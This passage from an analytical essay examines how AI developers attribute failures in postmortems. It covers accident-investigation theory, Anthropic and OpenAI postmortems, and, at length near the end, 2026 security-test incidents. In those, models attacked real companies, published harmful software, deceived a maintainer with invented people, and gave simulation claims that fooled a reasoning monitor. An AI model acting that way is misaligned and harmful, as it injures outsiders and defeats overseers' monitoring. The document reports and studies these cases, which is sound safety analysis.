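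Cook adds two claims that cast doubt on lists of fixes. The mixture of hidden faults changes constantly, so an identical accident was already very unlikely and preventing it achieves little. Fixes also tend to make a system more complex, which creates more opportunities for hidden faults. Both claims are plausible for a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, but Cook's treatise is a short set of propositions with hardly any data behind them. Its central formula, that every contributing fault is necessary, is also too narrow. It implies that removing any one fault would always prevent the accident, which is true of the invented chatbot at a threshold of 10 but false at 8.

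Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that looking for faults at all can lead investigators astray. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had tested it again. The reaction produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, and this trapped the gas in the reactor. The pressure rose until the reactor exploded, even though the protective devices had worked as their designers intended.

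Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Investigators should ask which limits the system had to stay within, who or what was supposed to enforce them, and what each controller believed about the state of the system. They then look at three levels: the events, the conditions that produced them, and systemic factors such as poor management of change. Fixing the systemic factors protects against the widest range of accidents. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Leveson's method, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, use "root cause seduction" for the illusion of control that comes from assuming there is a root cause. According to the notes, people who assume this fix symptoms but not the process that led to them, and have the same accident again.

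This approach suits a merged model update, in which every change may do what its own team intended. There is still little evidence that it works better than older methods. Leveson, who devised it, acknowledges that there have been few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, a standard method for finding dangerous deviations in a process. In the best of them, experts using HAZOP on a fertiliser plant recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for shutting off a gas valve, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Whichever method is better, the number of recommended actions is a poor measure of an investigation's quality.

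Investigators' assumptions also affect what they find. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the model of accidents built into a technique shapes the procedure and therefore the results. In the domino model of the 1930s, four of the five dominoes mainly concern the person involved, so investigators who use it will tend to find that somebody was careless. By the same logic, investigators who assume that every accident has many causes will tend to find many.

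### The case for naming one cause

Cook's argument depends on a system having many layers of defence. Where there are few, one fault can be enough to cause a failure. When someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the new instruction could affect replies directly, without other faults. The lack of a proper review was perhaps a second factor, as a defender of Cook might say, but an investigator can say this about any failure, because some safeguard would always have prevented it.

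Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the Swiss cheese model, quote Reason's admission that the model's academic weakness is that it is "irrefutable". After any accident, someone can draw the slices and find the holes. They also quote Reason's 1997 remark that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards tracing errors remote in time and place from the accident. They cite a 2004 complaint by Young and colleagues that investigations could become a witch-hunt for latent offenders when the main factor was an ordinary human error.

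Leveson criticises Reason's Swiss cheese model as the old domino model under a new name, and says it wrongly assumes that defences are independent. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that critics have focused on the simplified drawing from 2000 and ignored Reason's richer earlier versions. Independence still matters for chatbots, because training and an A/B test that both rely on users' approval can miss the same faults.

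Naming one cause also shows engineers what to change first. A finding that "reward signals, memory, data and testing all contributed" doesn't show an engineer what to do that night, and it can leave every team believing that the main problem belonged to another team. A blameless postmortem can avoid this second problem by giving every contributing factor an owner. This applies to repairs the approach that courts take to liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in ordinary cases where several people's acts combine to cause a harm, courts hold each person fully liable.

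A multi-factor explanation avoids the objection that it can't be disproved if it predicts specific test results. For example, suppose developers claim that the model fails only with all three changes, and that removing any one brings it below the threshold. That claim would be disproved if a version with only two of the changes failed. Saying only that "many factors contributed" is compatible with any result. A claim that feedback alone was responsible is just as easy to test by adding feedback to the old version. Developers who can't run such tests can at least state which results would change their minds.

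### Separate faults and interacting factors at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two postmortems that each name three causes. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's replies had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces this to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations.
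- A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.
- A fault in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for those chips, sometimes made the system discard the likeliest next word.

Each bug could damage replies on its own, and each needed its own fix. But an engineer who applied the but-for test to the general complaint that Claude had got worse might have concluded that none of the three was a cause, because fixing any one would have left the other two. This resembles the threshold-of-8 example, though the solution is simpler, which is to divide the complaint by symptom. Correcting the TPU setting should stop the stray Thai characters even if the other two bugs remain.

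The causes were hard to separate in practice because the bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the reports "didn't point to any single cause". Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. On 9 September the company reported on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two separate bugs and was still investigating. The postmortem, published eight days later, listed three. If the engineers had stopped at the first bug they confirmed, they would have correctly identified one cause but missed the other two.

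As Willison understood, the episode consisted of three separate bugs that happened to arrive close together, but two of them also involved interactions. The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests among servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The load-balancing change increased the share of requests affected by an existing error about twentyfold.

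The compiler fault is a better example of a joint cause. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped a likely word. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause. According to Anthropic, the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect replies. The visible harm required both the deeper bug and the removal of the workaround.

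The second postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, appeared in April 2026 and concerns changes to Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and related products:

| Change | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
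| A length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls these three overlapping changes. By Anthropic's dates, only the first two overlapped, and the third began six days after engineers had fixed the second. The three can't all have acted together, though someone who used the tool throughout could easily have experienced them as one long decline.

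The first two changes may have made each other worse between 26 March and 7 April, when some users could have had a model that both reasoned less and did not retain its reasoning. Anthropic gives no measurement of the combined effect. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first and was reasoning less deeply. Either of the two changes could plausibly have caused this, so the audit doesn't settle whether they interacted.

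Interactions can also hide a fault. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the clearing bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers failed to reproduce it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The same bug probably also led to seemingly unrelated complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly, because it forced the system to reprocess text it would normally have stored.

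Anthropic claims an interaction only for the length limit, an instruction that told Claude to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. It writes that the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The broader evaluations mattered as much as removing the lines, because removing a line shows its effect only if a test measures what the line damages.

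The published result supports the claim that the line did harm. It doesn't show that the line needed the other changes to do it, as these invented scores illustrate:

| Prompt | Score if the limit is harmful alone | Score if it is harmful only in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 100 | 100 |
| Old prompt with the limit | 97 | 100 |
| Other changes without the limit | 100 | 100 |
| Other changes with the limit | 97 | 97 |

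An ablation of the new prompt compares only the last two rows, and the drop is 3 under either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, engineers would have to test the old prompt with the limit added. Anthropic may have done this, but its postmortem reports no such result. The test would be easy to run on a system prompt, and the developer would learn whether the other prompt changes also need attention.

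InfoQ takes a user's experience as further support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The user wrote a script to counteract the length instructions and got better results. But the script targeted five supposed failures at once, including the model's tendency not to reread its source material, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the damage came from the length limit.

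## Why developers settle on one cause

Testing combinations of changes takes time, and a developer whose chatbot is misbehaving in public has to say something before its engineers finish. It must also consider its reputation, its revenue and possible lawsuits. But accident investigators with no commercial interest narrow their explanations too, so a narrow postmortem is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

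### Speed

An early report can contain only what engineers have found so far. If removing the first factor they find stops the complaints, they have less reason to look for a second. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on what he was thinking as teams met to examine the flattering GPT-4o update: "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." OpenAI published its single-cause explanation the next day and one that combined several factors three days later. Anthropic also listed more bugs in its postmortem than on its earlier incident page.

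In both cases the developer identified more causes when it had more time, as we would expect if haste had limited the first account. But we can make this comparison only when a developer publishes a second account, which one that stopped at its first answer would not do.

Developers have good reasons to report the first cause they find. Engineers often find a factor first because its effect is large, and users need a repair that week. The early report does harm when everyone treats its provisional answer as final.

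### Reputation

Customers have no reason to distrust the rest of a product when a fault is confined to one update or one line of a prompt, but a fault in the training method is more worrying because the same method will produce the next model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the March version OpenAI restored when it rolled back the April update, was also sycophantic, and that the company did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. An explanation limited to the April update made GG look safe to restore. However, Altman said publicly that more than one update had the problem.

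Bettman and Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Board Room*, analysed the letters to shareholders in 181 annual reports. Companies attributed bad results to external, temporary and uncontrollable causes more than they did good results. A developer that writes "we weighted feedback wrongly" in a postmortem doesn't fit this self-serving pattern, because the cause is internal and the developer could have controlled it.

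Salancik and Meindl (1984) found a pattern closer to the AI cases. In *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control*, they studied the explanations that 18 corporations gave over 18 years. Managers of companies with unstable results were reluctant to blame outside events. They accepted responsibility for failures as well as successes, and when they admitted failures, they also replaced executives or took other visible action. Salancik and Meindl interpret this as a way to appear in control. A chatbot developer that admits one mistake and announces one fix may give the same impression, whether or not it intends to.

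These studies concern financial results, and they measure what companies wrote without establishing what caused the results. A manager who planned carefully for success may sincerely believe that unexpected events caused a failure.

### Lawsuits

A full account of what went wrong is useful to anyone suing the company. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, so a developer can roll back a model without creating proof of fault. A court may still admit the repair for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes this. But several federal appeals courts have declined to extend the rule to the investigation behind a repair.

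Companies keep investigations confidential mainly by putting lawyers in charge of them. As Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), attorney-client privilege can cover a consultant's communications with the lawyer who hired them to help with legal advice. Work-product immunity covers documents prepared in reasonable anticipation of litigation. An investigation that serves ordinary business needs has a weaker claim to either protection, and a postmortem published on a company's website is not confidential.

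Courts have refused such claims. After thieves took the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, a federal court ordered the company to give its forensic report to the plaintiffs. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) says lawyers responded by further limiting written reports and recommendations. One law firm's advice, quoted in Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*, was to consider having no investigative reports prepared and to separate recommendations from findings.

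Schwarcz and colleagues found the same habits in 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report on a breach, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups".

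Lawyers' caution about recommendations can also keep contributing factors out of a report. One lawyer described investigators who propose nine improvements. If the report lists all nine, the client adopts three, and one of the other six would have prevented the next attack, the report becomes evidence of negligence. Some lawyers also worried that recommending a safeguard implies that its absence caused the breach. By this reasoning, a report with one cause and one completed fix is legally much safer than one with nine causes and three completed fixes.

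The lawyers interviewed were also more willing to commission a report when the client's security had been good, and several avoided commissioning one when it had been very poor. The existing reports therefore underrepresent the worst failures.

The study is about cyberattacks, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots. It also suggests that a cautious lawyer would often rather a company say nothing than give a tidy explanation. Such a lawyer would probably want to delete OpenAI's statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

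### Usage and investors

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an announcement to all OpenAI employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

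The pressure soon increased. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December and asked staff to delay work on autonomous agents and advertising in order to improve ChatGPT. Delaying advertising put the product's appeal ahead of a new source of income.

The Code Orange memo is better evidence of a continuing incentive, since it came five months after OpenAI's April and May statements about GPT-4o and can't explain them. OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. A developer that pursues such a target may find, if it investigates thoroughly, that the target contributed to the failure. Blaming the weight of one training signal is more convenient, because the developer can change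 the weight and keep the target.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful. That is reasonable, but the measure, like an A/B test, can't distinguish usefulness from flattery.

Developers that need investment have another reason to present a fault as small. OpenAI, valued at $500 billion in late 2025, needed billions more for staff, chips and data centres. Someone deciding whether to buy shares in a developer can largely ignore a mistake in one update, whereas a flaw in the training method could delay or weaken every later product. But the law discourages developers from understating a fault, since a company that misleads investors when it sells shares may have to compensate them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries document the financial pressure on OpenAI but report no case in which it changed the wording of a postmortem.

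### Habits of investigators

Investigators can arrive at a narrow explanation even without a commercial motive, because their model of accidents shapes what they find. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) traced this effect in eight accident investigation manuals. The causes investigators found then became the list of things to fix. An AI team with good tools for inspecting reward signals and poor ones for studying long conversations will tend to find faulty reward signals.

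NASA's formal rules for when to stop asking "why" have informal counterparts elsewhere. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, list three that the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described. The search typically ends when:

- information runs out
- a familiar abnormal event offers a reasonable explanation
- a cure is available

The second rule depends on what the audience already believes. The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* (2026), an essay for scuba divers, retells Rasmussen's example of a house fire. People readily accept a short circuit as the cause where open wiring and wooden houses are common, but where houses are brick, they ask why the fuse didn't blow. "Users like flattery" is equally easy to accept as an explanation of why a chatbot flatters.

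The third rule appears to be common in practice. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2010) reports interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields. Many ended their analysis at "preventable causes", where they could find a practical remedy. This is sensible for someone who has to recommend something, but a factor nobody can yet fix, such as the way people's approval shapes training in general, may be left out of the record, so that nobody takes responsibility for it.

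People also find a tidy story satisfying, which is part of what John Carroll, a researcher at MIT, meant by "root cause seduction". *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, a chapter on accident investigation, makes the same point by citing Nietzsche, who thought people seize on a familiar explanation because the unknown frightens them. Developers probably feel this fear more strongly when hundreds of millions of people use their product.

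Independence does not remove these habits. Cedergren and Petersen analysed all 35 railway accident reports of the kind they were studying that three independent Scandinavian boards issued in 2008 and 2009. They classified every sentence that described a cause:

| Level of the cause | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, physical processes and the actions of staff | 72% | 68% | 78% |
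| Company and management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Regulators, associations and government | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The median report contained 78 such sentences at board A, 33 at B and 6 at C, yet the proportions were similar. A long list of causes can therefore be as narrow as a short one. Boards A and B used formal methods and C did not, so using one seems to have made little difference. Cedergren and Petersen suggest that investigators concentrated on what they knew, since most came from technical or operational jobs. That is plausible, but because all three boards recruited similar people, the comparison can't show what investigators with other backgrounds would have found.

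Extra time may not help either. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares three reports on the death of a heart patient at a Swedish university hospital. Doctors had moved the patient to another intensive care unit because beds were running short, and a nurse later found the patient lifeless. The hospital investigated for 4 months, the health regulator for 24 and the national accident authority for 33, and their reports ran to 14, 18 and 81 pages. All three reports placed the causes close to the death in time and place and described them as departures from a norm. This is only one case, and Wrigstad and colleagues began from the view that investigators choose causes rather than find them, but it suggests that a longer investigation won't necessarily identify a wider range of causes.

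*The context and habits of accident investigation practices* surveyed 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services. A majority thought their investigations were free from pressure to follow a particular direction, though respondents did complain of too few staff. Their answers are evidence against the idea that every narrow report reflects someone's instructions, but people can miss pressures they are used to, and these investigators didn't work for AI companies.

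### How many public reports name a root cause

The Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, collects public reports of software failures. In 2021 it held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, and ITOps Times reported that only a quarter identified a root cause. The article presented this as a shortcoming, but Courtney Nash, who created the database, argues in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022) that the term "root cause" creates an artificial stopping point and can lead to blame.

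The database includes social media posts and status pages, many of which may give no cause at all, so the figure does not mean that three quarters of companies described several causes. The label also doesn't show how many causes a report contains; Google's example has two root causes. Someone would have to read the reports and count the causes to find out how often companies settle on one.

By 2022 the database covered nearly 10,000 incidents. Verica, the software reliability company behind it, announced that root cause analysis was in decline, because the number of reports using it had not grown in proportion to the collection. Practice might have changed, or the newly added reports might just have been shorter or come from different companies. Verica was also hardly neutral, as its press release called root cause analysis "shortsighted". Still, most public reports in the database don't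 use the term, which shows that naming a root cause is a choice.

### What a motive proves

A developer with a motive to name one cause may still be right, but the motive reduces how much a reader can learn from the report. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all failures have a single sufficient cause. When a failure has one, a disinterested investigator and a developer under pressure each report a single cause 95% of the time. When a failure has several causes, the investigator wrongly reports a single cause 30% of the time, and the developer does so 90% of the time.

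- After the investigator's report, the chance that there really was one cause is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%.
- After the developer's report, it is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%.

The developer's report barely changes the reader's original 50% estimate. It doesn't make a single cause less likely either, so rejecting the explanation because of the developer's motive alone would also be a mistake. The reader needs evidence that would look different if the explanation were wrong, such as the results of adding the named change to the old version.

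Developers also publish things that hurt them. In its second post on GPT-4o, OpenAI blamed more of its own work than it had in the first. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued the company. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which a purely defensive company would not have said during a lawsuit over such conversations.

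Admitting fault may benefit a company. In *Mea Culpa* (2004), Lee, Peterson and Tiedens studied the annual reports of 14 companies over 21 years. Companies that blamed bad results on internal, controllable causes had higher share prices a year later. Those companies may have been better run, so the correlation doesn't prove that the admissions raised their share prices. But it does undermine the argument that every admission must be sincere because admitting fault is always against a company's interest.

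A complicated account can also be self-serving. If eight teams each contributed a little, no executive has to answer for the decision to launch. Some added factors lie outside the company. Altman wrote that serious problems could arise "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", which may be true but makes the users' condition part of the explanation. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Readers therefore have reason to ask what evidence supports each extra factor and who benefits from including it, just as they would for a single cause.

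### Telling strategy from haste

Haste, strategy and habit can all produce the same one-cause report on the first day. They differ in what the developer knew at the time and in what happens afterwards:

| | Haste | Strategic framing | Investigators' habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the writers knew | Only the named cause, with tests still running | Other likely causes, which they left out | Only the kinds of cause they usually look for |
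| Effect of more time | New causes appear in a revised account | The omissions remain | More detail about the same kinds of cause |
| Direction of the errors | Some make the company look worse than it should | Nearly all favour the company | They follow the team's expertise |

OpenAI's first post seems hasty rather than strategic, because the company expanded the explanation on its own within three days. But the August summary again mentioned only feedback, three months after the fuller May post, and haste can't explain that. OpenAI may have wanted to close the matter, or may just have needed to summarise an old episode in a sentence. The omission concealed very little, since the May post remained available.

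Dated drafts, internal test results and the messages between engineers, lawyers and communications staff would settle such questions. If a draft listed memory as a likely cause and a later edit removed it without new evidence, that would be strong evidence of framing. Outsiders are most likely to see these documents through a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may advise staff not to write them.

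## Checking the first explanation against later evidence

Outsiders rarely see the drafts and messages behind a postmortem, but they can compare it with what the developer or others learn later. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that models had acted against real people or companies during security tests. Investigators kept working on all three cases after the first announcements, and in Anthropic's case they overturned the company's main conclusion within six weeks.

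### Anthropic's first diagnosis

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a practice machine to find hidden information, called the flag. Developers want to learn how well a model can hack, so they switch off the filters that would normally stop it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later.

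Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and it entered a security company's systems through one of them. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it recognised the company was real.

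Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. Anthropic reasoned that the models mistook the real systems for part of a simulation because it had told them they were offline.

Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed to the incidents, including unchecked internet connections, a lack of live monitoring and prompts that set no limits on where Claude could look. It also said that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have. But most of these factors, and most of the promised changes, concerned the test environment. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting, but it warned that three uncontrolled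 incidents could not establish a trend.

### How Anthropic tested what the models had written

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) already blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and concluded that the models had shown *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and *recklessness* (a willingness to do harm to finish a task). Anthropic admitted that in July, when it wanted to disclose quickly, it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

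The number of incidents had changed too. The AI agents Anthropic used to search its records in July had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

To test the July reading, researchers first reread the reasoning each model had written between its actions. They also showed each result from Mythos 5's incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1%. The gap may be partly due to the researchers asking the copies directly. But Mythos 5 had described 72% of the results as part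 of the simulation, so it had not simply overlooked the question.

The researchers then cut the transcript off at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. By action 250 of about 1,880, the figure had fallen to roughly 15%. The model also admitted possible harm more often, in 27% of answers rather than 13%, when researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. These answers are weak evidence on their own because small changes in wording altered them.

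*Resampling* comes closest to a but-for test. Researchers return to a point in the transcript, change one piece of evidence, and run the model forward many times to see whether it still attacks. The results differed between the models:

| Model | What researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | It said they might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before (45%) |
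| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of losing its original target |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | It still engaged the target in about 67% of runs, against 69% before |
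| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | The rate fell to 23%, and it mostly just read pages |

In July, Anthropic attributed all three incidents to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. That explanation does not fit Opus 4.7 well, because the model had recognised a real company and assumed that it had permission. For the research model, the lack of a way out seems to have mattered a good deal. Mythos 5 appears to have continued because of its own earlier actions. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

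Resampling also undermined the most encouraging observation from July, that the research model had stopped its attack. When researchers replayed the moment where it stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic had been lucky to see it stop when it did, although it might still have stopped later in the other runs.

Researchers also studied the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it produces each word, using a tool that translates them into short descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, but at 44 of these, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The descriptions can contain made-up details, so Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

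Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience with them. This ranking is slightly odd, since the mistake in July was taking written reasoning at face value. The resampling results are better evidence about causes because only one thing changes at a time, but each rerun starts partway through a transcript that may already contain bad behaviour.

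### Replaying the situation with other models

To avoid that weakness, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and ran models through them from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. Severely harmful actions included deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

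Anthropic doesn't make clear whether each model had 150 runs or the 150 were split among all eight models. Even if they were split, a gap of about 50 points would be hard to attribute to chance. A difference of 2 points is too small to justify ranking Opus 5 above Mythos 5.1.

The absolute rates are harder to interpret. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. When the newer models did harm, they had always correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated. A model that behaves badly only in simulations it recognises is less worrying than one that mistakes the real world for a simulation, and researchers can't tell from this test which kind the newer models are.

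A low score in this exercise evidently doesn't mean that a model is safe to run with an open connection, which is another reason not to find the newer models' scores reassuring. Opus 4.7 did severe harm in only 22% of its simulated runs, yet it attacked a real company in four separate runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improve on Mythos 5, but both did severe harm more often in the simulation than Opus 4.7.

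Anthropic's summary also overstates how far Mythos 5 stands out. It says Mythos 5 performed worse than every other production model across all the replications. But in a separate set of exercises testing whether models would try to leave their isolated environment, Anthropic's own figures are 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

### A contributing factor in training, but no root cause

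Anthropic searched the training process for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a definitive root cause. Mild versions of the reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes it checked. Their frequency did not rise as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them.

The search did turn up a decision that Anthropic now regrets. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. The other trained without them, and staff found it much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic released it. The company says that removing the exercises "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual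 misalignment.

Unlike the other version, the released one also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that has learned not to ask questions might also be less likely to check whether a target is in scope. Anthropic doesn't suggest this explanation, but comparing the two versions could not rule it out.

A later experiment gives better evidence about the exercises. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it with a broader set of exercises. Its average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased. In the released Mythos 5, the score had fallen only to 4.1. Anthropic therefore has a fix that appears to work, even though it can't say what caused the problem.

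Anthropic also tested whether cheating during training could be a cause. It trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. Such training was therefore enough to produce the attack in that simulation, but it can't be the whole explanation for Mythos 5, which scored zero there and 82% in the other exercise. Anthropic also says that cheating in training was not the sole cause.

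### Why both diagnoses can be right

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it is probably right, since a model with no connection can't reach an outside company. But the harm also depended on how the models used the open connection. In July, Anthropic had treated the connection and the models' conduct as rival explanations, when they were joint causes.

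The difference affects the choice of fixes. If the models had sincerely misunderstood their situation, a monitor that reads their reasoning would be a sensible safeguard. Anthropic tested one such monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's claims to be in a simulation persuaded the monitor as well. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

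Testers also can't always close the connection, because some want a model to have internet access. On 28 July, two days before Anthropic published its first diagnosis, AISI found that Mythos 5 had misbehaved on a connection that the institute had opened on purpose.

### AISI's August list and October experiment

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

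AISI gave four contributing factors:

- The agents pursued their goal persistently.
- The task was hard, and faulty prompts sometimes made it look impossible.
- Internet access was open, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs live.
- No instruction told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the connection.

Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that AISI's longer technical report lists five possible factors, and mentions the safety filters that AISI had switched off.

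AISI checked its records to see whether one factor, the faulty prompts, explained the agents' bad behaviour. If the prompts had been the only cause, agents with correct prompts should have behaved well. Some did not, so AISI concluded that the faulty prompts could not fully explain the behaviour. It left open whether the agents had understood that they were dealing with real people.

AISI returned to that question in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario but changed one of the conditions described in the August list, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it often said that attacking would be harmful when they asked it separately. This is strong evidence that a mistaken belief about the target was not enough to explain the attack.

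The October result is also worse than Anthropic's, since Mythos 5 abandoned its original route when Anthropic's researchers stated flatly that the system was real. The scenarios and wording differed, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that a warning that worked in one reconstruction will work in another. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they behave better or because they are better at recognising a test.

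In September, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. In October, it published its assessment of the AISI incident and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The September finding was true of those four incidents' transcripts, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting what the same model did in AISI's test.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

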